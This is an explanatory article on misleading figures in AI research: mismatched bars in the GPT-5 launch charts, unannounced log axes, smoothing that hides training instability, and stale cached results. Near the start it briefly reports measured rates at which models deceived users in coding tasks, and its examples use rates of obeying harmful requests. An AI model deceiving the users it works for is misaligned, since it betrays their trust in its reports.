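On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream with bar charts in which some bars' heights didn't match their printed numbers. One chart showed scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. GPT-5 had two scores, 74.9% and 52.8%, while the older model o3 had 69.1% and GPT-4o had 30.8%. The data visualization site FlowingData pointed out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were equally tall. The bar for 52.8% was taller than both.

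A truncated axis can't explain why the 52.8% bar was taller than the 69.1% bar, because truncation changes the ratios between bar heights but not their order. Clipping could make two unequal bars the same height, but it couldn't reverse their order either. At least one bar or label had to be wrong, and a viewer could tell that from the chart alone.

A second chart compared how often the models deceived users in coding tasks. It labelled GPT-5's rate as 50.0% and o3's as 47.4%, yet o3's bar was about three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI's website later gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. Since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, the bars in the livestream were about right and the error was in GPT-5's label. In the SWE-bench chart, the labels were correct and the error was in the bars.

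OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the two faults were different. He wrote on Reddit that "the numbers here were accurate but we screwed up the bar charts" and that another slide had wrong numbers, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* quotes his explanation that staff "were working late and were very tired, and human error got in the way".

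Many people suspected that GPT-5 had drawn the charts, and PC Gamer joked about it in its headline, but no source establishes that a model drew them. Landymore notes in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it used GPT-5 for them. Altman's explanation of human error doesn't settle the question, since that could include failing to check a model's chart.

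OpenAI added a note to the corrected SWE-bench chart that the scores came from 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on those 477, which is about 357 solved. Over all 500, its score could be anywhere from 71.5%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 76.1%, if it solved them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, which is inside that range, so the two scores aren't enough to tell which model was better.

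Other mismatches are too small to notice without measuring. Fung (2026), in *Directionally correct bars*, examines a chart from social media that shows company acquisitions. Its bars are in the right order, but one that should be ten times as tall as another is not quite nine times as tall. Truncating the axis would have made the ratio larger than ten, so that isn't the cause. Fung, who writes the blog Junk Charts, says he is starting to see many such charts, though he doesn't say what produces them.

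With three or more bars, an auditor can test the heights even if the axis is truncated or has no tick labels, because truncating a linear axis keeps the differences between bars in proportion. For values of 18.0%, 11.4% and 8.2%, the differences are 6.6 and 3.2 points, so the first drop in height should be about 2.1 times the second. Mismatches between bars and their printed numbers are easier to prevent in the plotting script. Matplotlib's `bar_label` function takes each number from the bar itself, whereas a typed number may not match the bar. If the underlying value is wrong, both the bar and its label will be wrong.

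### The Statistics Netherlands test

The study by Suleymanli and colleagues gives some idea of how often models make mistakes with axes and quantities. They wrote 25 questions about seven tables published by Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, and asked eight models to write a charting script for each question. The models saw the column names, a sample row and a description of the data, but couldn't run their code or look at the chart. People judged each of the 200 attempts on 22 yes-or-no criteria: eight about the chart's appearance, seven about the code and seven about the data. The table shows average scores out of 10.

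| Models and set-up | Appearance | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| o1-High, the best of the eight | 7.50 | 8.97 | 7.37 |
| o1-High with design advice | 7.80 | 8.91 | 7.03 |
| Claude 3.7 revising its own charts | 8.90 | 9.83 | 9.43 |
| Claude 3.7 with revision and design advice | 9.05 | 9.71 | 9.43 |

The models usually wrote sound code but often selected or combined the data incorrectly. Besides text dates, common faults included value axes that didn't start at zero and exaggerated small fluctuations, and axis labels that showed raw codes from the dataset. The study doesn't give a separate count for each. Some of the data errors may have come from the search program that chose a table for each question, because it ranked the correct table first in only 36% of cases. Suleymanli and colleagues say most of the other tables it chose were reasonable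 alternatives.

A chart can pass a list of questions about its axes and still not answer the request. When asked for the number of newborn boys and girls in each region of the Caribbean Netherlands, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 grouped the births by year instead of by region. Both still got full marks for a correct horizontal axis, a correct vertical axis and clear axis labels. Each lost only one of the eight points for appearance and lost the rest under code and data.

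Claude 3.7 did much better than the eight models in the one-attempt test when it could run its code, look at the resulting image and revise the script. It wasn't tested with a single attempt, though, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model rather than from revision. The charts also became more complicated with revision, and the scoring had no penalty for that. All of these models are now well out of date, and current ones routinely run their own code, so the score of 5.9 for data is a poor guide to what a researcher would get today.

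## Logarithmic axes that are not announced

A script can plot the right values under the right names and still mislead readers through the spacing of the axis. Equal distances stand for equal differences on a linear axis but for equal ratios on a log scale, where the step from 1% to 10% takes up as much height as the step from 10% to 100%. A reader who doesn't notice the log scale will misread most values between the ticks and misjudge how fast the lines rise or fall.

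### Distances, slopes and error bars

Suppose the share of harmful requests that one model obeys falls from 40% to 20% during training, and another model's share falls from 8% to 2%. On a linear axis, the first model's line drops further (20 percentage points against 6). On a log axis, the second model's line drops twice as far as the first's, because its rate has halved twice. Both charts are correct, but the linear one suits readers who care about how many harmful answers were avoided, and the log one suits readers who care about proportional improvement.

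A straight line on a log axis means the value changes by the same percentage at every step. If a rate halves between tests, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, it appears as a curve that levels off on a linear axis and as a straight descending line on a log axis. A reader who mistakes the log axis for a linear one will expect the rate to reach zero soon, although it fell by only one percentage point between the last two tests.

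A log axis makes symmetric error bars lopsided. With 500 requests, the filtered-data model's final rate of 8.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, but the lower half of its error bar is drawn about 35% longer than the upper half.

A log scale is the right choice when ratios matter more than differences, or when the values cover such a wide range that a linear axis would squash the small ones together. Training compute, dataset size and rates of rare failures often qualify. On a linear axis from 0 to 20% that is 400 pixels high, rates of 0.4% and 0.02% are less than eight pixels apart, even though one is twenty times the other. *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022), a study of misleading charts, treats unsuitable log scales and unsuitable linear scales as two forms of the same problem. Exponential growth shows fewer meaningful patterns on a linear scale, but a log scale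 can mislead people who look only at the curve.

### How a script sets the scale

In Matplotlib, changing one word is enough:

```python
ax.plot(run["step"], run["rate"])       # linear vertical axis
ax.semilogy(run["step"], run["rate"])   # log vertical axis
```

`semilogy` does the same as `ax.set_yscale("log")` followed by `ax.plot`. The log scale applies to the whole panel, so a script that draws nine lines with `plot` and the tenth with `semilogy` puts all ten on a log axis. Matplotlib doesn't change the axis label, so a label such as "Requests obeyed (%)" stays the same, and nothing updates the caption.

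Tick labels usually show that an axis is logarithmic, because Matplotlib's default log ticks are powers of ten such as 10⁰, 10¹ and 10². But a script can replace them with ordinary numbers. With ticks at 8, 12 and 18%, a log version of the harmful-requests figure has three evenly spaced labels that look normal, though the lower interval covers four percentage points and the upper one six. Reading the axis as linear causes little error over such a narrow range, since the midpoint between 12% and 18% stands for 14.7% instead of 15%, but the error can be very large over a range of 1 to 100%.

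Authors can avoid the problem by describing the axis in the caption. For example, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) gives the formula for an unusual horizontal axis in a figure caption.

### Logged data on a linear axis

A script can also take the logarithm of each value and plot the results on an ordinary axis. The lines have the same shape as on a log axis, but the tick labels show logarithms instead of percentages. The final rates of 11.4% and 8.2% become 1.06 and 0.91 in base 10.

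Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales*, part of a course on misleading uses of data, warns that a reader who misses the word "Log" in such a chart's title will get the scale completely wrong. Powers of ten along an axis are much harder to overlook. If a script plots logged values and its author forgets to update the axis label, the word doesn't appear at all. Python's `np.log` takes the natural logarithm, which turns the two final rates into 2.43 and 2.10. Under the old label "Requests obeyed (%)", these values look like plausible rates for two rather safe models.

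This fault is also harder for a program to find. As the R guide *Using a Logarithmic Axis* points out, the axis is technically still linear and only the plotted quantity has changed, so checking the figure object's scale setting won't reveal the problem. Comparing the plotted values with the results table will expose it.

### From pixels to values

To read a value off a rendered image, an auditor needs two ticks with known values. Call the values v₁ and v₂ and their pixel positions p₁ and p₂. For a mark at pixel p, first calculate how far it lies along the way from the first tick to the second:

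t = (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

The value is then

- linear axis: v = v₁ + t × (v₂ − v₁)
- log axis: v = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^t

The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because the log formula uses only the ratio of the two ticks.

Suppose the 1% tick is at pixel 400 and the 100% tick is at pixel 200. (Image files usually count pixels from the top, so higher values have lower pixel numbers.) A mark at pixel 300 is halfway between the ticks, so t = 0.5. On a linear axis, its value is 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5%. On a log axis, its value is 1 × 100^0.5 = 10%. Using the wrong formula gives an answer about five times too high or too low.

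Determining which formula applies requires a third tick, because either formula fits two ticks perfectly. If the image has a tick for 10%, it will be at pixel 300 on a log axis and near pixel 382 on a linear one.

The two axes also differ in how precisely they can be read. On this log axis, a one-pixel error changes any reading by about 2.3% of its value. On the linear axis, it changes any reading by about half a percentage point, which hardly matters at 80% but is a quarter of the value at 2%.

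AI models have trouble with this conversion. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to read values from figures in biology preprints, then compared the answers with the preprints' released data. Among the wrong answers they inspected, models generally recognised a log axis but often misplaced values between its ticks. One model gave 300 for a true value of 252.59, an error of 19%. On the 200-pixel log axis above, those two values would be only about seven pixels apart.

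### Missing zeros

A log axis cannot show zero, because each tenfold decrease takes up the same height and no number of them reaches 0%. This is a problem for safety experiments, in which zero is often the best possible result. If a third model in the example obeyed none of the 500 requests at any test, its line would be missing from the plot, and the safest model would look as if the laboratory had never tested it. The only sign of the model might be a legend entry without a visible line.

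Matplotlib's *Log scale* describes two ways of handling zeros and negative numbers. Masking ignores them, while clipping replaces them with a tiny positive number. Suppose a model's rates at the five tests are 18%, 4%, 1%, 0.4% and 0%. With masking, the line ends at step 3000, as though the run had crashed before the last test. With clipping, it drops almost vertically just after step 3000 and leaves the plot. Neither version shows a point at step 4000, and Matplotlib gives no warning if the figure contains any positive values.

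Clipping is the default. According to Matplotlib's *API Changes in 2.1.1*, the developers had switched to masking one version earlier but reversed the decision because it disrupted more than they had expected. The choice also affects error bars. For a model that obeyed 2 of 500 requests, the usual formula gives 0.4% plus or minus 0.55 points, which reaches below zero. Masking makes such a bar vanish, whereas clipping extends it to the bottom edge of the plot. (The formula is unreliable for such small counts anyway, and a Wilson interval, which never goes below zero, would be better.)

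The course slides *Coordinate Systems & Scales* recommend using a linear axis for data with zeros, or adding a tiny amount such as 0.001. Adding an amount makes the zero visible, but its position depends on the amount chosen. Adding 0.001 to every percentage puts the last test 2.6 decades (tenfold steps) below the one before it, while adding 0.1 puts it only 0.7 decades below. A distinct marker at the bottom edge, labeled "0 of 500", is more accurate. The caption can add that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

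### The symmetrical log scale

Matplotlib's `symlog` scale can display zero because it is linear near zero and logarithmic further out. The `linthresh` setting determines where the scale changes. Its documented default in Matplotlib 3.5.1 is 2, so percentages from 0 to 2% are plotted on a linear scale and higher ones on a log scale. If the results table stores rates as fractions between 0 and 1, they all fall in the linear part, so the axis is linear even though the script sets it to `symlog`.

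With the default settings, the stretch from 0 to 2% is roughly as tall as one decade, so small values sit close together. The drop from 0.2% to 0.02% takes up about a tenth of the height it would have on a log axis with decades of the same size.

Matplotlib's *Symlog scale* also warns of an abrupt change in slope where the linear and logarithmic parts meet. At the default settings, a smoothly falling line becomes more than twice as steep below 2%, which could look like a sudden improvement in training. The guide suggests the `asinh` scale as an alternative without this kink. For `symlog`, it recommends setting `linthresh` close to the smallest absolute value in the data, so that few points fall in the linear part. That advice fails if the smallest value is zero, but the smallest possible nonzero rate with 500 requests is 0.2%, so setting `linthresh=0.2` leaves only zeros below the threshold.

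### How readers misjudge log plots

Scientists often misread log plots even when the ticks show the scale. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Each respondent saw graphs with either two linear axes or two log axes, chosen at random. On the study's overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the log graphs. On one item, the figures were 86% and 9%.

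An earlier summary of the survey, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), breaks the results down by type of question. The graphs showed how rabbit and chipmunk populations changed with distance from the edge of a habitat.

| Question | Correct on linear scale | Correct on log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Does the population rise or fall? | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| Which population changes more steeply? | 86% | 32% |
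| Is the population at the edge positive, zero or negative? | 92% | 43% |
| Does the change speed up, stay constant or slow down? | 91% | 30% |

Seeing that a line falls is therefore no evidence that a reader has understood the axis, and neither is confidence. In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, his account of the project, Menge reports that respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to their understanding, and that age and career stage made no difference. A referee who helped get an earlier version of the paper rejected had misread distances of 1 to 100 metres on its log axes as 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰.

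The survey went to about 8,000 people and roughly one in eight responded, so the respondents may not be typical. It also tested graphs with two log axes, which are probably harder to read than a training curve with one.

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned about 2,000 US residents to see total COVID-19 deaths on a linear or a log scale, then asked in which of two periods deaths had increased more. In their summary for the London School of Economics, they report that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the log group, which is worse than guessing between the two periods. On a similar question about an invented disease, the regression results imply that 92% of the linear group and 10% of the log group answered correctly.

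Both groups predicted too many deaths for the following week. The actual number was 54,256, while the log group predicted 71,250 on average and the other group 63,429. The groups were about equally confident. These participants had read an explanation of their scale, which readers of an unannounced log axis don't get.

However, the questions favoured the linear graph. One commenter on the summary objected that they all concerned changes over about a week, which are easy to judge from a linear slope, and that a log graph might work better for seeing whether transmission had slowed. The researchers agreed they couldn't rule this out. The evidence on attitudes is also mixed. Romano and colleagues found that the scale affected people's worry and policy preferences, but they cite a Canadian study by Sevi and colleagues that found no effect.

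Two newer experiments suggest that the harm depends on the task. In *ChartAttack* (2026), inappropriate log scales cut the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth, while truncated axes had no significant effect. In *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024), people read single values about as accurately from a log scale as from three alternative designs. They estimated ratios less accurately from the log scale than from two of those designs, even though log scales are meant to show ratios. Familiarity with log scales had little or no correlation with performance.

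### A checklist for the scale

- **Tick spacing.** Measure the distances between at least three labelled ticks. Equal distances between 0, 5 and 10 indicate a linear axis, and equal distances between 1, 10 and 100 a log axis. Neighbouring ticks on a log axis may be more than a factor of ten apart, since Matplotlib sometimes labels only every third power, such as 10⁰, 10³ and 10⁶. A label of 0 rules out an ordinary log axis but not `symlog`.
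- **Minor ticks.** Small unlabelled ticks that crowd together towards each power of ten are typical of a log axis. Their absence proves nothing, because many chart styles remove them.
- **The code.** Search the plotting script for `set_xscale`, `set_yscale`, `semilogx`, `semilogy`, `loglog`, `logy=True` and `log=True`. On the figure object, `ax.get_yscale()` returns the vertical axis's current setting. Search the processing script as well for functions such as `np.log` and `np.log10`, since logged data leave that setting at "linear".
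- **The caption.** Check that the caption or axis label names the scale and, for logged data, the base. Then count the zeros in the results table and make sure that the figure or caption accounts for each one.

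## Smoothing and downsampling that hide instability

A training curve usually shows the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. The log may hold a loss value for each of 100,000 steps, and these values jump around because every step uses different data. Scripts and logging tools therefore average neighbouring values (smoothing) or keep only some of them (downsampling). Either can remove the evidence that a run became unstable.

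### What a moving average does to a spike

A running average replaces each value with the mean of a window around it, such as the 100 steps on either side. An exponential moving average uses only the current value and earlier ones. If x_t is the recorded loss at step t, the smoothed loss s_t is

s_t = w × s_(t−1) + (1 − w) × x_t

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher weight gives a smoother line. At w = 0.9, each new value contributes a tenth of the result.

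The first few steps need a correction. If w = 0.9, the average starts from s_0 = 0, and the first recorded loss is 2.0, then s_1 is only 0.2, and the curve seems to climb from near zero. Dividing s_t by 1 − w^t fixes this. At step 1 the divisor is 0.1, which gives 2.0.

Suppose the loss is steady at 2.0 late in training and jumps to 10.0 for one step. With a smoothing weight of w = 0.9, the smoothed peak is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 10.0 = 2.8, and at w = 0.99 it is 2.08. On a 400-pixel axis from 0 to 12, the recorded jump is 267 pixels tall, while the smoothed jump at w = 0.99 is less than three. Smoothing also makes the spike last longer. At w = 0.99, the smoothed spike takes 69 steps to shrink by half.

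Smoothing lowers long spikes less than short ones. The table shows the highest point of the smoothed line when the loss stays at 10.0 for 1, 4 or 150 steps.

| Smoothing | 1 step | 4 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Exponential, w = 0.9 | 2.80 | 4.75 | 10.00 |
| Exponential, w = 0.99 | 2.08 | 2.32 | 8.23 |
| Running mean, 201 steps | 2.04 | 2.16 | 7.97 |
| Running median, 201 steps | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

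The running median completely removes any spike of 100 steps or fewer and shows longer ones at full height.

Smoothing also flattens early spikes less than later ones. At step 2 the corrected average includes only two values, so the same one-step spike reaches 6.02 even at w = 0.99. If a curve looks rough at the start and calm afterwards, smoothing may be part of the reason.

### Delay, and the ends of the curve

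An exponential moving average lags behind the data because it uses no future values. On a steadily falling loss, the lag grows to w / (1 − w) steps, which is 9 steps at w = 0.9 and 99 at w = 0.99. Weights & Biases' *W&B Smoothing Features* lists a related drawback, an artificially reduced slope. On a steady fall, this appears mainly at the start, while the lag is building up. Smoothing also makes sudden changes look gradual. If the loss drops from 3.0 to 2.0 in one step, the smoothed line at w = 0.99 takes 69 steps to get halfway. Two identical runs smoothed with different weights will therefore seem to learn at different times.

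A centred window avoids the lag by using values from both sides, and ArcGIS Pro's *How Time Series Smoothing works* describes it as usually more stable and less biased. At the ends of the curve, however, half the window has no data. NumPy's `convolve` function in "same" mode fills the missing half with zeros. With a steady loss of 2.0 and a 201-step window, this makes the line sink to about 1.0 over the last 100 steps, which looks like a sudden improvement in the model. The pandas function `rolling` leaves the ends blank by default, so the line stops 100 steps early. Shrinking the window near the ends keeps the line complete but makes a falling curve start slightly too low and finish slightly too high.

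Errors at the end of a curve are serious because readers often take the final value as the result. A run can also fail at that point. If the loss jumps from 2.0 to 10.0 for the last five steps, the exponential average at w = 0.99 finishes at 2.39.

### Points that never reach the script

Downsampling can hide a spike even if the plotting script applies no smoothing. If a logging tool keeps 1,000 of 100,000 steps at random, a one-step spike has a 99% chance of disappearing before the script runs, and a four-step spike has a 96% chance.

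Keeping every 100th step gives a 1 in 100 chance of catching a one-step spike at an arbitrary step. But if the loss spikes every 1,000 steps, perhaps because the program reloads its data then, the plot will show either all the spikes or none of them.

Downsampling also strengthens any smoothing that follows. At w = 0.99, a smoothed spike takes 69 points to halve, which is 6,900 training steps if each remaining point stands for 100 steps.

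### TensorBoard and Weights & Biases

TensorBoard, a free viewer for training logs, and Weights & Biases, a commercial service that stores and charts them, both smooth and downsample the data they plot. TensorBoard's source code sets a default limit of 1,000 values per series for ordinary numbers such as the loss. It samples them at random but by default always keeps the latest value, so the end of the line is up to date even when the middle is sparse. The log file on disk still contains everything the training program wrote.

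The option `--samples_per_plugin scalars=0` should make TensorBoard keep every value, according to the help text quoted in *tensorboard doesnt show all data points*, a copy of a Stack Overflow discussion. But one commenter there tried it and lost all the points. Setting a number larger than the number of steps is a sensible alternative. Plotting scripts often read the same files through the Python class `EventAccumulator`, which has its own limit. The code in *event accumulator* keeps 10,000 values by default and all of them if the limit for scalars is 0.

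By default, Weights & Biases divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each, according to its documentation page *Point aggregation*. It also calculates each bucket's minimum and maximum, but the shading that shows them is off unless the user selects it. The documentation calls this default mode "full fidelity" and describes it as preserving spikes. Yet with 100 steps per bucket, a one-step spike appears on the line only if it falls on the last step. Zooming in makes the buckets smaller and can eventually show every point.

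An earlier version of the *Point aggregation* page said the tool averaged each bucket instead of taking its last value. Averaging would turn the jump to 10.0 into a point at 2.08, so the same log could produce different charts before and after the change.

The alternative mode samples 1,500 points at random. Weights & Biases' support page *What happens when I log millions of steps to W&B?* gives the limit as 1,000 instead and adds that refreshing the page changes which points appear. Either limit would lose most short spikes in a long run. A script can get the complete data by calling `run.scan_history()`, but a person or model can easily confuse it with `run.history()`, which returns a sample of 500 points by default.

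*Default Line Plot sometimes does not show outliers, even without enabled smoothing*, a GitHub issue copied on Lightrun, describes a user investigating slow training steps. One Weights & Biases chart showed a spike in total step time at step 1564, but the chart of data-loading time seemed to have none. When the user zoomed in, the second chart selected step 1563 instead.

TensorBoard and Weights & Biases both offer the exponential average with the early correction, and Weights & Biases' *What formula do you use for your smoothing algorithm?* states that its formula matches TensorBoard's. This average was the Weights & Biases default in an earlier version of the documentation, but *Smooth line plots* describes the current default as a time-weighted version that adjusts w for the spacing of the points and the range of the horizontal axis. If the range grows from 10,000 to 100,000 steps, the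 same slider setting averages over ten times as many steps. Readers therefore can't tell how strong the smoothing was from a caption that gives only the slider setting.

### Lines across missing steps

Matplotlib joins consecutive points with a straight line, however far apart they are. If a log has no values between steps 40,000 and 50,000, the chart shows smooth progress across the gap. The missing steps may be the ones where the run collapsed, because a collapse can turn the loss into NaN ("not a number"), and a script that calls `dropna()` deletes those steps before plotting.

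Matplotlib leaves a gap if the script keeps the missing steps in the table as NaN. Smoothing can close that gap, because the pandas exponential average, `ewm().mean()`, carries its last result forward across missing values. According to Trainy's documentation, Pluto, another experiment tracker, leaves buckets without points empty and does not interpolate across them. Small markers at the recorded points also help show gaps when there are few enough markers to see individually.

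### A mean that hides a collapsed run

Averaging over runs can hide instability, just as averaging over steps can. Suppose the laboratory trains the filtered-data model ten times with different random seeds. Nine of the models obey 7.0% of the harmful requests and the tenth obeys 19.0%, which is worse than before fine-tuning. The mean is 8.2%, the same rate as in the original example, and the mean line doesn't show that one run went wrong.

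Error bars may not help much. The standard error here is 1.2 percentage points, so a band of one standard error runs from 7.0% to 9.4%. The median is 7.0% and doesn't reflect the bad run. A band from the minimum to the maximum reaches 19.0%, and plotting each of the ten runs as a thin line would show that a single run is responsible.

If the failing run crashes and stops logging, the mean can even improve, because most scripts average whatever values exist at each step. In this example, the mean would fall from 8.2% to 7.0% as soon as that run dropped out. Printing the number of runs averaged at each point exposes this.

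An average curve can also have a shape that none of the individual curves has. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on individual tokens during training. For many tokens, the loss drops fairly abruptly, but the drops happen at very different times, so the overall curve is smooth. The paper plots examples with a strong signal, which illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is. The full set of a million token curves is public, however.

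### The spikes in K2-Horizon

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes an unusually well-documented case in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on a family of six open language models. The team released the training logs and counted the loss spikes at every logged step. It trained the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, in two phases of 210,000 and 240,000 steps.

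To find spikes, the team compared each loss y_t with m_t, the median over a preceding window that spans 1% of the run:

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 × MAD_t)

MAD_t is the median distance between each loss in the window and its rolling median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike episode starts when z_t exceeds 5 and ends once z_t has stayed below 2 for three steps. Medians work well here because a spike barely changes them.

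In one phase-1 episode, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a jump about 15 times the usual fluctuation. An exponential average at w = 0.99 would reduce that peak to 0.892. Half of the phase-1 episodes in the model's final history lasted four steps or fewer. A random sample of 1,000 steps from that phase would have about a 2% chance of including any part of a four-step episode.

The raw curve of the final history is also incomplete. When training went wrong, the team or its monitoring program restarted from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and discarded the steps after it. On one discarded branch, the loss began to rise at step 84,114, climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not rise this way on the second pass, so even an unsmoothed plot of the final history doesn't show the instability.

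| | Episodes in the final history | Episodes on discarded branches | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 69% |
| Phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 35% |

The 222 discarded episodes include repeats, because a spike that recurs on a replay counts again. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that got as far as step 199,538 spiked there again. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but more spikes followed, and the run later restarted more than forty times from step 200,500. Most of this can be ignored when judging the final model, but someone planning a similar run would want to know about it, since the discarded steps also used computing time.

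The figures in *K2-Horizon* mostly make their choices clear. One shows every step in grey behind a running median and gives the median's window, 201 steps. Another compares four smaller models, and its caption states that it uses every 100th step of the final history. A third also shows a running median, but its caption omits the window. In the team's previous report, *K2-V2* (2025), a caption notes that the loss curve excludes regions "erased via restart".

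Even a complete loss curve may not show instability. During a later training stage of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores on two benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next. The K2 Team reports no corresponding loss spike. But the accompanying figure shows the loss only at the checkpoints, so a reader would need the full log to confirm that the loss didn't spike between them.

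### How much a hidden spike matters

Many spikes do no lasting harm. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes the training of a Portuguese language model whose gradient norm (the size of the proposed change to the model) normally stayed near 0.10 but once reached 24.5. The loss recovered within a step or two of each spike. *BioMatrix* (2026) tested checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful damage, but heavy smoothing might have hidden the spikes that prompted this test.

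A spike's duration is a useful warning sign of harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and have little effect, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. Smoothing and random sampling hide narrow spikes most effectively, so they usually remove the less harmful kind. Hiding them is still a problem if the paper being audited claims that training was stable.

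The size of a loss spike can be a poor guide to how serious it is. Marin, an open project that trains language models, saw many spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, and the loss recovered quickly from most of them. But after one that Marin called the "Bad Spike", which was tiny in absolute terms, the loss did not return to its old level. Marin tried limiting the size of updates, skipping bad steps and changing the optimizer, but none of these fixed the instability. The spikes disappeared after the project added QK-Norm, which rescales some of the vectors inside the model's attention layers.

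### When smoothing helps

A small, lasting shift like Marin's is easier to see in a smoothed curve than in a raw one. If the noise is independent from step to step, an exponential average with smoothing weight w multiplies its standard deviation by √((1 − w) / (1 + w)). At w = 0.99, this reduces a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.007. Two runs whose losses differ by 0.03 would overlap almost completely in the raw plot but form two distinct lines in the smoothed one.

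Wilke's *Visualizing trends* notes that readers of a time series often care more about the trend than about individual points. Stanford DAWN's *Automatic Time Series Smoothing with ASAP* (2017) reports that smoothing made people up to 38% more accurate at identifying anomalies in charts and up to 44% faster. These are best-case figures from a page promoting a smoothing tool. Its example is two centuries of English temperatures, in which a 25-year average shows a rise that seasonal swings had hidden. That rise lasts for decades, so the example provides little evidence about how smoothing affects one-step spikes.

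*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) handles the trade-off well. It names the method (a Gaussian average with a standard deviation of 20), explains that smoothing helps readers distinguish similar curves, and prints the raw curves beside the smoothed ones.

### Showing the trend and the spikes

The simplest remedy is to draw the raw values faintly behind the smoothed line, as Weights & Biases does by default. This works only if the raw line includes every logged step. Even then, a single spike in a pale, thin line is easy to overlook, and when a figure shows several runs, their raw lines may cover each other.

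A band from the minimum to the maximum is clearer for long runs. This script calculates both from the complete log in blocks of 100 steps:

```python
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

run = pd.read_csv("results/loss.csv")
smooth = run["loss"].ewm(alpha=0.01).mean()   # w = 0.99
blocks = run["loss"].groupby(run["step"] // 100)
low, high = blocks.min(), blocks.max()

fig, ax = plt.subplots()
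ax.fill_between(low.index * 100, low, high, alpha=0.3)
ax.plot(run["step"], smooth)
fig.savefig("loss.png")
```

In pandas, `alpha` is 1 − w, and `ewm` applies the early correction by default. If the loss is 2.0 with one jump to 10.0, the band reaches 10.0 in that block. A band of one standard deviation around the block's mean would reach only about 2.9. Axis limits set to fit the smoothed line would cut off the top of either band, so the limits are worth checking after adding a band.

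The caption should give the smoothing method, its window or weight, any downsampling, and any discarded branches of the run. For example, a caption could read, "The line shows training loss at every logged step, smoothed with an exponential moving average (w = 0.99). The band shows the minimum and maximum in each block of 100 steps. Steps discarded after three restarts are not shown."

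## Stale, hard-coded and invented data

A figure with the right labels, a sensible axis and no smoothing can still show the wrong numbers if the plotting script takes them from the wrong place. The script may read a stale file, left over from an earlier run and mistaken for the current one. It may contain hard-coded values that a person or a model typed in. Or it may plot invented data, which it generates as a placeholder when the real data are missing or fail to load.

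Suppose the laboratory in the harmful-requests example trained its filtered-data model twice. The first filter missed some documents, and at step 4000 the model still obeyed 51 of the 500 requests, or 10.2%. The laboratory fixed the filter, trained the model again and got the original example's 8.2%. A figure that uses the first run shows a gap of 1.2 percentage points between the filtered-data model and the model it is compared with, instead of 3.2. The figure looks normal because 10.2% was a real result of the first run.

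### Cached results tables

Counting the verdicts in a large raw log can take a while, so many scripts save the results table and reuse it:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import pandas as pd

table = Path("results/rates.csv")
if table.exists():
    rates = pd.read_csv(table)
else:
    rates = count_verdicts("logs/eval.jsonl")
    rates.to_csv(table, index=False)
```

After the second training run the log has new verdicts, but the script finds the old table and never opens the log.

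The sign of stale data in the code is the `exists` check. File times usually reveal it too. The command `ls -lt logs/eval.jsonl results/rates.csv rates.png` lists the three files from newest to oldest. If they are up to date, the image comes first, then the table, then the log. If the log is newer than the table, the table is probably stale.

This comparison should also include the processing script. If the laboratory corrects the faulty division behind the 6.6% in the first section but keeps the cached table, the 6.6% stays in the figure even though the table is newer than the log. The build tool Make can catch both faults if the log and the script are listed as inputs to the table, because it rebuilds a file whenever one of its listed inputs has a later modification time.

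Modification times become unreliable once files move between computers. Git doesn't store them, so in a fresh clone a two-year-old table looks as new as every other file. A hash of the file's contents doesn't change when the file is copied, and neither does a run identifier stored inside the table.

### The "latest file" rule

Some scripts look for the newest results instead of naming a run:

```python
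path = max(glob.glob("runs/*/rates.csv"), key=os.path.getmtime)
```

A script that loads the most recently modified table may not load the one from the most recent run. The latest table could be an earlier run's table that a colleague has since recalculated, or one from a quick trial with 20 requests to check that the test program worked. The plotted values can reveal such a trial, because with 20 requests every rate is a multiple of 5%, rather than 0.2% as with 500 requests.

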